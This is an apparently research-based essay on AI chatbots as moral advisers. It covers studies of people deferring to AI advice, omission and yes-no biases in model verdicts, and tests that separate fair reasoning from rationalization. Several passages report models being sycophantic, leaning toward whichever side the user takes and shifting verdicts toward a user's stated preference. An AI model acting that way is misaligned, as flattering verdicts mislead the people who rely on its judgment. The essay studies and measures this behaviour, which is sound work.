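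If people hold these beliefs to protect their standing in a group, evidence should have little effect on those whose friends share the belief. Yet among the quarter of participants whose friends and family agreed with them most, the standard conversation still reduced belief by 7 points more than the unrelated one, compared with 13 points in the whole sample. The researchers found no clear trend across levels of agreement, and the effect did not differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats.

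The results are less informative about whether better reasoners are easier to correct. In data from 2024, people who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking changed their beliefs more. But they took the test about 12 days after the conversation, so being persuaded may have affected how open-minded they said they were. In the 2026 data, more educated people changed their beliefs slightly less, a difference that may be due to chance (p = .056).

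### Accepting a verdict or its reasons

How advice changes someone's mind matters more when the question is moral. If the woman concludes that she was rude only because the chatbot said so, she is deferring to it, and she adopts its mistakes along with its insights. If the chatbot reminds her of the two days' notice, and she sees for herself that she could have objected earlier, she is responding to a reason. She can apply that reason to the next quarrel, and she can reject it if it is bad.

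In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tried to separate these two processes in three studies of everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online. Participants answered on a 100-point slider from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

In the first study, 189 people in the UK read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all of the advice, but half the participants were led to believe that the author was a philosopher with a doctorate. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the supposed author had no detectable effect on how far the advice swayed them.

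The second study varied the adviser's track record. Its 490 participants first asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions, and it gave half of them sensible answers and the other half absurd ones. For example, it told one person with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. All participants then read sensible advice about the laptop or a used car. Those who had seen absurd answers thought much less of AdviceAI, but its advice changed their minds about as much as it changed the other group's. Perhaps the reasons convinced them, since they were evidently not deferring to a source they trusted.

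The third study tested that possibility with 663 people. AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option, but gave either good reasons, no reasons, or ridiculous reasons, such as that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated. The version without reasons restated the dilemma to keep the length similar. The recommendation alone made answers 6.9 points more selfish, and adding good reasons did not significantly increase the effect. Advice with ridiculous reasons made answers 6.9 points more altruistic. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if it does, defer to it.

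Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found much the same with a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. However, the evidence for deference has some gaps. The averages in the third study imply a shift of about 10 points with good reasons, 3 more than without them. Landes and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in final answers, or nearly 9 points here, so they could have missed a modest benefit. No group answered twice without advice, so some of the shift may have come from reading about the extra $100 again. The good reasons were also mostly things that participants could have thought of themselves, such as why $300 is better than $200. A reason that draws attention to an overlooked fact might have a larger effect.

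### From facts to morals

The two sets of results seem to conflict, since evidence accounted for most of the persuasion about conspiracy theories, but reasons added little to the advice about the laptop. One likely explanation is that the conspiracy theorists had held their beliefs for some time and could cite evidence for them, while the people advised about the laptop had only just heard about the uncle. A recommendation without reasons may be enough to change a weakly held opinion.

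The conspiracy results should carry over best to moral errors that come from factual errors. If the woman has convinced herself that the visit was a surprise, the chatbot can quote her account back to her. Someone who supports a harsh policy because they overestimate a danger may change their mind when they see the figures. But more evidence won't settle how much courtesy a tired person owes her partner's friends.

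In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. Each version made people give more weight to the considerations it stressed. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their attachment to rules and 0.98 in their attention to consequences. Two weeks later, when participants judged the same dilemmas alone, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. In a second experiment, such shifts also affected how people evaluated social and political policies.

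Neither version detectably reduced the weight participants gave to the other kind of consideration. They may therefore have learned to notice something they had neglected, which would be an improvement under almost any moral theory. But they may just have remembered what the chatbot said about each dilemma.

A smaller experiment is harder to see as moral education. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if a person's rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who completed the follow-up, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when the chatbot urged leniency, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it urged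 strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later, though only 26 people had rated any act low enough to be included. Ratings hardly changed after conversations on neutral topics.

The chatbot's position was based on the participant's initial view, not the merits of the case. Participants found it about as convincing as the neutral chatbot, and they still changed their opinions. A lasting change of opinion therefore doesn't show that advice has corrected an error. Whether it does depends largely on whether the adviser's judgment is sound.

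### Biases in the advice

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared four models from 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) with 285 Americans. The models and participants answered 13 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted dying and whistleblowing, and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the models were more altruistic than people on the group problems. On the dilemmas, the models were more inclined than people to recommend doing nothing, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. They also leaned toward answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

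Both biases appeared again with dilemmas based on posts from r/AmITheAsshole, where human participants showed neither. The researchers also compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found strong bias in the one trained as a chatbot but not in the one without that training. Maier told Dolan that training a model on what companies and users consider good chatbot behaviour seems to have caused the problem.

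A preference for inaction is hard to tell apart from an opinion about the outcome. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates them by asking about each dilemma twice. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is badly hurt and suffering. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down if the driver tells him to, and the question is whether the driver should. In the second, the friend is about to put it down, and the question is whether the driver should stop him. If a model answers "no" both times, following its advice leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second, so the outcome it recommends depends on what would happen if the driver did nothing.

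On 218 such pairs, the eight main models chose inaction both times in 6% to 55% of cases. In all three model families tested, the larger model did so less often. In the Llama 3.1 family, the rate was 49% for the smaller model and 11% for the larger. Among five additional models, the rate was 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12% for Grok 4.3. These rates overstate how common the bias is, because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. The five additional models averaged 17% on these dilemmas but under 8% on a random selection.

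They also tested whether different ways of reasoning would help. The table gives averages for the eight main models.

| Instruction to the model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then answer | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
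| Answer, imagine the reverse situation, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Thinking step by step before answering reduced the bias toward inaction, but sometimes replaced it with a bias toward action. Of the 343 pairs of answers that no longer favoured inaction, 73 favoured action both times. Reconsidering an answer made the bias toward inaction worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that once a model has given an answer, its further reasoning may rationalize it. The prompts differed in other ways too, so this is only one possible explanation, but the result is a reason to doubt that a model will correct itself when asked to consider the other side.

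The sensitivity to wording persists in newer models. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports 1.35 million trials on 20 dilemmas with ten models in 23 configurations, and every configuration showed at least one effect of the answer format. A consistent model that answers "yes" when asked whether it approves of an action should answer "no" when asked whether it opposes it. Without thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias toward "no" of 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. With thinking, the bias fell to about 0.2. GPT-5.6 Luna seemed almost unbiased on this test, but when the answers were labelled A and B, it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed. That bias was 0.42, and more reasoning reduced it only to 0.22.

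Huang also found a simple remedy, which was to let models state their decisions in their own words. They then nearly always gave a definite decision, and those decisions agreed well with their ratings on a graded scale (median correlation 0.87). People who ask a chatbot for advice usually get this kind of answer, so the yes-no results probably exaggerate the problem for them, although a model's answers can be consistent and still be wrong.

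Nobody has yet measured how much these biases sway users, as Maier acknowledges. The deference studies give some reason for concern, since people who check only for obvious nonsense would probably miss a bias that shows up only when someone rewords the question.

### Verdicts, arguments and questions

Designers could build an adviser so that people depend less on its judgment. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai distinguish authority from inspiration. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she has to trust his authority, but if he points at the window, she can see for herself. Landes and colleagues argue that moral advisers should work by inspiration, like pointing at the window. They favour a Socratic design, in which the model asks users questions instead of telling them what to do.

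A verdict from a model can change people's answers, but not necessarily for the better. In the second of the laptop studies, selfish advice changed answers by 22 points on average, and altruistic advice by only 15. Setting out the reasons on both sides seems safer. The conspiracy experiments offer some support for this, since a model told only to inform people reduced false beliefs about as much as one told to persuade them. But the evidence on those theories was heavily one-sided, and the evidence in a quarrel may not be. Since readers often take a neutral reply as approval, a balanced answer might also leave the woman as sure of herself as before.

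The evidence for having a model ask questions is mostly indirect. In the general-knowledge study that Mercier and Sperber describe, people became less overconfident only when they were asked for reasons against their answers. A chatbot might therefore do better to ask the woman what her partner would say she had left out than to ask why she felt entitled to send his friends home. But when philosophers were asked to consider both sides of the boxcar cases, the order of the questions still affected their answers.

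The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) describes an assistant of this kind, called Pip, which was instructed to get people to reflect on a problem without giving them the answer. That trial concerned biases in decision-making, though. None of the experiments described here compared verdicts, balanced arguments and questions on the same moral dilemmas.

Questions can also steer a person's moral judgment. "How do you think his friends felt?" and "Had you had any rest that day?" lead toward different verdicts, and someone who believes she reached her conclusion alone may be less likely to suspect the adviser of influencing her. A Socratic chatbot also doesn't help a person who abandons it after a few questions for one that tells her she was right.

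The main argument for accepting these drawbacks is that moral judgment needs practice. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai draw on the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who calls the loss of such practice moral deskilling. People who always follow satellite navigation get worse at finding their way, and people who always ask a chatbot what they owe others might likewise get worse at working it out. Losing a sense of direction may be acceptable in exchange for a better tool, but on this view moral skill is valuable in itself, and proficiency at something else can't make up for its loss. Merely following good advice also doesn't prepare a person to decide in the middle of a quarrel, when there is no time to consult anyone.

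There is little evidence of moral deskilling itself. The closest finding comes from *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), in which conversations with a model corrected people's beliefs, but by the fourth week participants had become significantly worse at judging new items without help. This suggests that a skill can weaken, but it concerns judgments of fact. People have also long taken moral advice from friends, priests and books without obviously forgetting how to judge. A chatbot differs mainly in being always available, so the risk probably depends on whether people consult it about every quarrel or only the few that puzzle them.

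## How could moral improvement be told apart from better rationalization?

Suppose the woman asks a chatbot about every quarrel for a year. By the end she explains her verdicts fluently, feels sure of them and rarely contradicts herself, and her friends find her reasons persuasive. These changes may mean that she has become a fairer judge of her own conduct, but they would also appear if she had only become better at defending herself.

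A fluent argument shows that a model can argue well, but not how it reached its verdict. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas, then challenged each model's argument with critical questions suited to its type. For example, a model that appealed to consequences could be asked how likely they were. The models' average scores for their defences ranged from 0.71 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet every model whose reasoning the researchers could read, at least in summary, switched argument types between its reasoning and its answer to the user on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Appeals to consequences made up about 8% of the arguments in the reasoning and 16% of those in the justifications given to users. A single model sorted the arguments into types, so some of these switches may be labelling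 errors.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether moral judgment has improved, because it can depend on how someone tells the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had four models judge 2,939 posts from r/AmITheAsshole and edited versions of them. When the researchers retold the posts in the third person, the models explained their verdicts in more confident language, and 27% of the verdicts changed. Consistency is no better a guide, since Uhlmann's liberal students gave almost identical answers about both victims in the trolley story, but those answers depended on which name they had seen first.

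Readers' approval is also weak evidence. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, readers rated a model's moral evaluations higher in quality than people's, especially for acts that directly harmed someone. The model may have been more impartial, as the paper suggests, or it may just have written better. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) asked 586 people to compare answers to moral problems, and these readers rated professional philosophers' answers no higher than other people's. Either the philosophers reasoned no better than the others, or the readers couldn't tell that they had.

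A useful test needs a situation in which a fair reasoner and a skilled rationalizer would respond differently.

### Changing who benefits

The most direct test is to swap which party is the user and check whether the verdict depends on the facts or on who is asking. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 60 disputes, including one between roommates over washing up. Every prompt contained both parties' accounts, and only the order of the accounts and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed. A model that judged only the content would therefore support the same position under either label.

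In all 60 disputes, Qwen2.5-7B favoured a position more when it was the user's. GPT-4.1 did so on average, but in a minority of disputes it was biased against the user. An average bias near zero could therefore result from opposite biases cancelling out. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it biased against the user overall.

Christian and Mazor also showed each model the verdict of a copy of itself that had seen the people identified only by neutral labels, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 accepted this verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't, so the model still leaned toward the user after seeing an impartial answer.

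Passing a swap test shows that a verdict doesn't depend on the labels that changed. The test is harder to run on real quarrels, where usually only one side has written an account. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) avoided retelling disputes from the other party's side because the rewriting could distort the case. Testing a single reply may also understate how much the answer depends on who tells the story. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) tested relationship advice from GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that the advice to the two sides differed modestly at first but more in later replies. Some labels also matter morally. If two drivers want the same parking space and one is disabled, a judge who ignores the disability may be less fair.

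Another test is to fix the standard before anyone knows whom it will favour. The woman and her partner might agree in January that two days' notice is enough for a visit, then apply that rule to a quarrel in March. Neither could have chosen the rule to win that particular quarrel. But if only he has friends who visit, both could have predicted whom the rule would help. A rule fixed in advance may also be bad, and a new case can reveal the flaw.

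A dispute about MOREBENCH, a test of moral reasoning with thousands of expert-written criteria, shows how hard it is to judge a revision made after the results are known. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the test's low scores understate what models can do. They report that 44% of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's own requirement that rubrics be general, and that rewriting them raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average. It counts in their favour that they were enforcing an existing rule. But they knew the original scores and thought them too low, and a critic who thought them too high might have searched for rubrics that were too lenient. The revision would be more convincing if someone who had not seen the scores had rewritten the rubrics.

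### Effort and cost

A fair reasoner should look as hard for reasons against a welcome verdict as for reasons in its favour. For a chatbot, researchers can start by counting how often it mentions the other person. Cheng and colleagues found that their agreeing model did so less often than the critical one. For a human reasoner, researchers can draw on the selective-checking model and compare how often she questions verdicts that please her with how often she questions those that don't.

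However, the woman could put equal effort into both sides without giving them equal weight. She could list three reasons for each and dismiss all of her partner's. If there is little to be said for one side, the list may also make the two look more balanced than they are.

Visible rechecking can mislead as well. In experiments by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, about 46% of the chains of thought from three reasoning models showed signs of it. A model's verdicts agreed across three wordings of the instructions in 38% of cases when it rechecked its answer under all three, compared with 76% when it never rechecked. Models mostly rechecked ambiguous dilemmas, so rechecking may not have caused the instability. But QwQ-32B rechecked often and was the least stable of the reasoning models tested, cycling through alternatives without settling on one.

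If a verdict requires the reasoner to do something she would rather avoid, that is evidence that she didn't choose it for convenience. If the woman concludes that she owes the guests an apology, she has to make an awkward phone call. Similarly, many ethics professors condemned eating meat, although most people find the opposite conclusion more convenient.

But a verdict against the reasoner's own interests can also bring rewards, such as the approval of vegetarian colleagues. Some people also blame themselves too readily, and a model can become harsh, as GPT-4.1 did when told not to be sycophantic. The test is more informative if it includes cases in which the reasoner did nothing wrong. If someone apologizes when she was wrong but not when she was right, she is responding to something other than whether the verdict goes against her interests.

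### Stability and agreement

Details that don't matter morally should not change a verdict. To know whether they do, researchers must first measure how often a model's verdict changes when it judges the same text again. In the Reddit experiment, the four models gave a different verdict on between 4% and 13% of posts when they judged them again without edits. Small edits, such as different weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range. Changing the point of view altered 24% of verdicts, well above it.

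Point of view is less clearly irrelevant. People often tell stories in their own favour, so a sensible judge may trust a first-person account less than a neutral report. One post came from a man who had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often made her anxious. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. The new sentence adds nothing about what he did, but it may indicate his attitude. A test of stability therefore depends on someone's moral judgment about which details count.

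Agreement between opposed groups is another promising sign. Suppose landlords and tenants start with opposite views on who should pay for a broken boiler, and each group consults a chatbot separately. If both reach the same answer, their initial wishes can't easily explain the agreement, because they wanted opposite answers.

They might still agree on something bad, such as dumping the old boiler in the woods, if the harm falls on someone else. They might also agree only because both defer to the same adviser. The chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment brought harsh and mild ratings closer together with advice that wasn't based on the merits of any case. Continued disagreement doesn't prove bias either, since the groups may have different prior beliefs.

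### Refuting a reason

If a reason supports a verdict, refuting the reason should make the person less confident in the verdict. Suppose the woman says she was entitled to send the guests away because the visit was a surprise, and the chatbot reminds her that she had two days' notice. She might become less sure, or she might say that the notice was too vague, then that she was tired, then that it is her home. If her confidence never falls, she is like the people who still condemned Julie and Mark after running out of reasons.

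Some verdicts, though, rest on several independent reasons and can survive the loss of one. A reasoner who gives in to every objection would also pass, so the test needs unsound objections as well as sound ones. Wang and Koch suggest a further control. They first record a model's own judgment and then, in one study, change only who is said to hold the opposing view. If the size of the shift in the model's judgment depends on the speaker, something besides the argument is affecting it.

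Henselmans and colleagues put critical questions to their models, and the results can be hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed at least one criterion in 55% of its scored defences, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4. Models that did badly usually hedged or narrowed their claims rather than contradicting themselves. The scoring recorded that a claim had become narrower but not whether the change was justified, so Claude may have been learning from good objections or avoiding commitment.

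A prejudiced but consistent judge passes several of these tests. A housing mediator might think young tenants are careless and blame them for any damage. He gives the same verdict whether the landlord or the tenant asks him, and he fixed his standard years ago. The weather and the wording of the complaint don't affect him. He even blames his own daughter when her landlord complains, although this causes conflict in his family.

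Changing the tenant's age while keeping the other facts the same would expose someone's bias against young tenants, but only if the tester thought of age. Showing him records that young tenants cause no more damage than others might also expose it, if he refused to change his mind. A test can rule out only the biases it looks for, so researchers need to combine several tests.

### The moral robustness study

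In June 2026, Tennant, Henke and colleagues published the largest attempt to combine such tests, *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*. They argue that scoring one answer at a time cannot separate a sound adviser from a sophisticated rationalizer, because many dilemmas have more than one defensible answer. A model that argues well for one conclusion might argue just as readily for another. They call it moral deliberative sycophancy when a model adjusts both its verdict and its justification to suit the user.

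The researchers took 200 dilemmas from *MOREBENCH*, half about everyday life and half about choices an AI agent might face. In one, someone with a small budget needs supplies for a charity event, but the cheap goods come from sweatshops. A scripted user described the dilemma, gave one reason for acting and one against, and asked what to do. The researchers varied the order of the reasons, whether they came in one message or two, whether the user leaned toward yes or no, and whether a further consideration came up. These variations produced 48,000 conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro.

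One of the four, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also rated every model's replies from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). Its ratings exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time.

| What changed | What a robust model would do | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| The user mentioned the weather | Keep its judgment | All four did |
| The user added a relevant fact | Take it into account | All did on average, by up to 0.66 points in the everyday dilemmas; Claude barely moved toward acting in the AI dilemmas |
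| The user stated a preferred answer | Keep its judgment | GPT and both Gemini models moved toward the user by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average; Claude showed no significant shift |
| The two reasons came in the opposite order | Keep its judgment | Recommendations reversed in 13% to 22% of cases |
| The reasons came in two messages instead of one | Keep its judgment | Recommendations reversed in 10% to 24% of cases |

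None of the models passed every criterion. The average shift toward the user was small, at most 6.5% of the scale, but individual shifts reached 75%. After the user stated a preference, models also used more language that seemed designed to justify it, particularly in the next reply. Some increase is to be expected, since a model can't endorse a preference before the user states it.

Tennant and colleagues compare a model whose verdict depends on the order of the reasons to a calculator that gives different answers for 3 + 1 and 1 + 3. The comparison is a little harsh. They did not repeat the conversations to measure how often a model changes its recommendation by chance, so randomness may account for some of the reversals. Randomness can't easily explain why all the models gave more weight to the last reason when the reasons arrived in separate messages, but order can carry information in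 ordinary conversation, because people sometimes save their main worry for last.

The conversations were also short and scripted, and all four models now have stronger successors. The mediator would do well on these criteria too, since none of them involves varying a tenant's age.

### Beyond verdicts

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, propose a broader way to evaluate models. They surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models from 2020 to 2025. All but one evaluated the models' verdicts, and 75% compared them with a reference standard such as the judgments of crowd workers. Only 39% assessed the quality of the reasoning, and none tested whether a model's justification had actually produced its verdict. (The studies with probes and edited chains of thought address that question.)

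They argue that researchers should ask whether a model is reasonable instead of whether it is correct, since reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems. On their account, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. The mediator treats similar cases alike by his own standards, but he can't give an adequate reason for blaming the young.

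They also want researchers to score moral sensitivity, the ability to notice which facts matter. Most tests make this easy by including only the relevant facts. A real account of the quarrel over the houseguests might describe the traffic, the film the guests were watching and what everyone ate, and mention the two days' notice in the middle of a sentence. A good adviser has to pick out that detail, and should also notice when a fact it needs is missing and ask for it. Only three of the 69 papers tested whether models recognise that they need more information.

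*Discerning What Matters* reports conflicting results on moral sensitivity. In the first experiment, six models answered questions about 12 published dilemmas, and readers judged four of the models better than ordinary people at identifying the morally important features, and none worse. The second experiment used 12 new stories that mixed the important facts with irrelevant ones, and three of the six models did worse than people. This was a high bar, because the researchers had selected the best human answer for each story. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

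A year later, some of the same researchers reached a more hopeful conclusion. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight newer models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, with and without distracting material. They then measured how similar the lists were in meaning. Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for lists from unrelated cases. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not the main content.

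This is encouraging, but the researchers point out that a model would score perfectly if it gave the same vague list for every version of a case. The measure also averages over all the features in a list. If a model lists ten features of the quarrel and a distraction makes it omit only the two days' notice, the score may hardly change, even if the verdict depends on that fact.

### What would count as improvement

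Which tests matter most depends on what moral improvement is. On one view, some moral answers are correct whatever anyone thinks, and judgment improves by getting closer to them. The mediator would then be mistaken even if nobody noticed. Consistency tests can expose errors, but a perfectly consistent set of verdicts may still be false.

Another standard is reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. The woman may believe that people can always decide who is in their home, then realise that she would be furious if her partner sent her friends away. She can narrow the principle or change her mind about the example. *Limitations of Computational Morality* says one advantage of the method is that it requires no particular moral stance, so people with different commitments can use it together.

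Under this standard, changing a rule after seeing whom it hurts may be legitimate learning. But a rationalizer can also reach equilibrium by always giving up whichever belief is least convenient. Researchers would therefore need to record which beliefs a person revises and whether the revisions keep favouring her, not just how well her final beliefs fit together. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes a system of several models that adjusts intuitions and principles to fit each other. The system rated its own advice highly for consistency and justifiability, but a skilled rationalizer would probably do the same.

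A more modest standard is whether an aid helps people live by the values they hold on reflection. The woman may say, when calm, that she wants to be generous to guests. A reply that excuses her on the night of the quarrel satisfies her at that moment but doesn't serve that value. Researchers could record her values beforehand and ask her weeks later whether she still endorses the verdict.

This standard respects disagreement but needs a limit. If the mediator sincerely values keeping young tenants out of good flats, an aid that helps him do so would count as an improvement. Snoswell and colleagues want models that users can steer toward different ethical frameworks, but only within reasonable bounds.

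### A factorial design

An experiment can measure both average quality and the congeniality gap by varying which aid people use and whether the correct answer is congenial to them. The simplest version uses cases with an agreed answer, such as moral questions that depend on a checkable fact. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Condition | Accuracy, congenial answer correct | Accuracy, uncongenial answer correct | Mean | Congeniality gap |
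|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 60% | 50% | 55% | 10 points |
| Aid X | 80% | 75% | 77.5% | 5 points |
| Aid Y | 90% | 50% | 70% | 40 points |
| Aid Z | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points |

Aid X raises the mean and halves the gap, while Z makes both worse. Aid Y raises the mean by 15 points but quadruples the gap, and all of its benefit comes in cases where the truth is welcome. By these measures, judgment with Y is both better on average and more motivated, though prior beliefs could also produce part of the gap.

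Whether X or Y is more accurate depends on *q*, the share of cases in which the correct answer is unwelcome. Average accuracy is 80 − 5*q* percent with X and 90 − 40*q* percent with Y, so Y is more accurate when *q* is below 2/7, or about 29%. A person who is in the right more than about 71% of the time would therefore make fewer mistakes with Y, the more biased aid.

She should still treat Y's two possible verdicts differently. Suppose the welcome conclusion is correct in 100 cases and the unwelcome one is correct in another 100. People using Y reach the welcome conclusion in 90 of the first group and 50 of the second, so it is right in 90 of 140 cases, or 64%. They reach the unwelcome conclusion in the other 60 cases and are right in 50 of them, or 83%. With X, the two figures are much closer, at 76% and 79%.

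In the same design, researchers could also measure each participant's reasoning ability, then randomly assign her a weaker model, a stronger model or no model. Another set of invented figures shows why both the user's ability and the model's capability matter.

| User's ability | Model | Accuracy, congenial | Accuracy, uncongenial | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | None | 55% | 45% | 50% | 10 points |
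| Lower | Weaker | 70% | 60% | 65% | 10 points |
| Lower | Stronger | 85% | 80% | 82.5% | 5 points |
| Higher | None | 65% | 55% | 60% | 10 points |
| Higher | Weaker | 78% | 68% | 73% | 10 points |
| Higher | Stronger | 95% | 65% | 80% | 30 points |

Here the stronger model improves everyone's average accuracy. Compared with the weaker model, it narrows the gap by 5 points among less able users but widens it by 20 among more able users, perhaps because the more able users know how to ask for the argument they want. An experiment that ignored ability would show only that the overall gap grew from 10 to 17.5 points.

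Detecting such a pattern takes many participants. With 200 people in each of the eight groups that use a model, and one judgment per person, the 25-point difference between the two changes would have a margin of error of about 16 points. Halving that margin would take four times as many people. Collecting several judgments from each participant would also narrow it.

When a quarrel has no known correct answer, researchers can measure the gap by assigning roles. Everyone would read the same facts about the houseguests, but half would imagine being the woman and half would imagine being her partner. The gap is the share of the first half who side with the woman, minus the share of the second half who do. If people judged fairly, the gap would be close to zero, whichever side they favoured.

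Measuring the average quality of moral judgments requires several substitutes for accuracy. Before seeing any answers, a panel could agree on the range of acceptable verdicts and the facts that a good answer must consider. Its members would then score the answers without knowing each participant's role or model. The panel should include people who usually disagree, since an AI aid that reflected the panel's prejudices would score well. Researchers could also check whether participants change their minds after a sound objection but not after an unsound one, and whether they still endorse their verdicts a month later. Reporting these scores separately would be better, because in a combined score, persuasive reasons could make up for a verdict that no reasonable person would accept.
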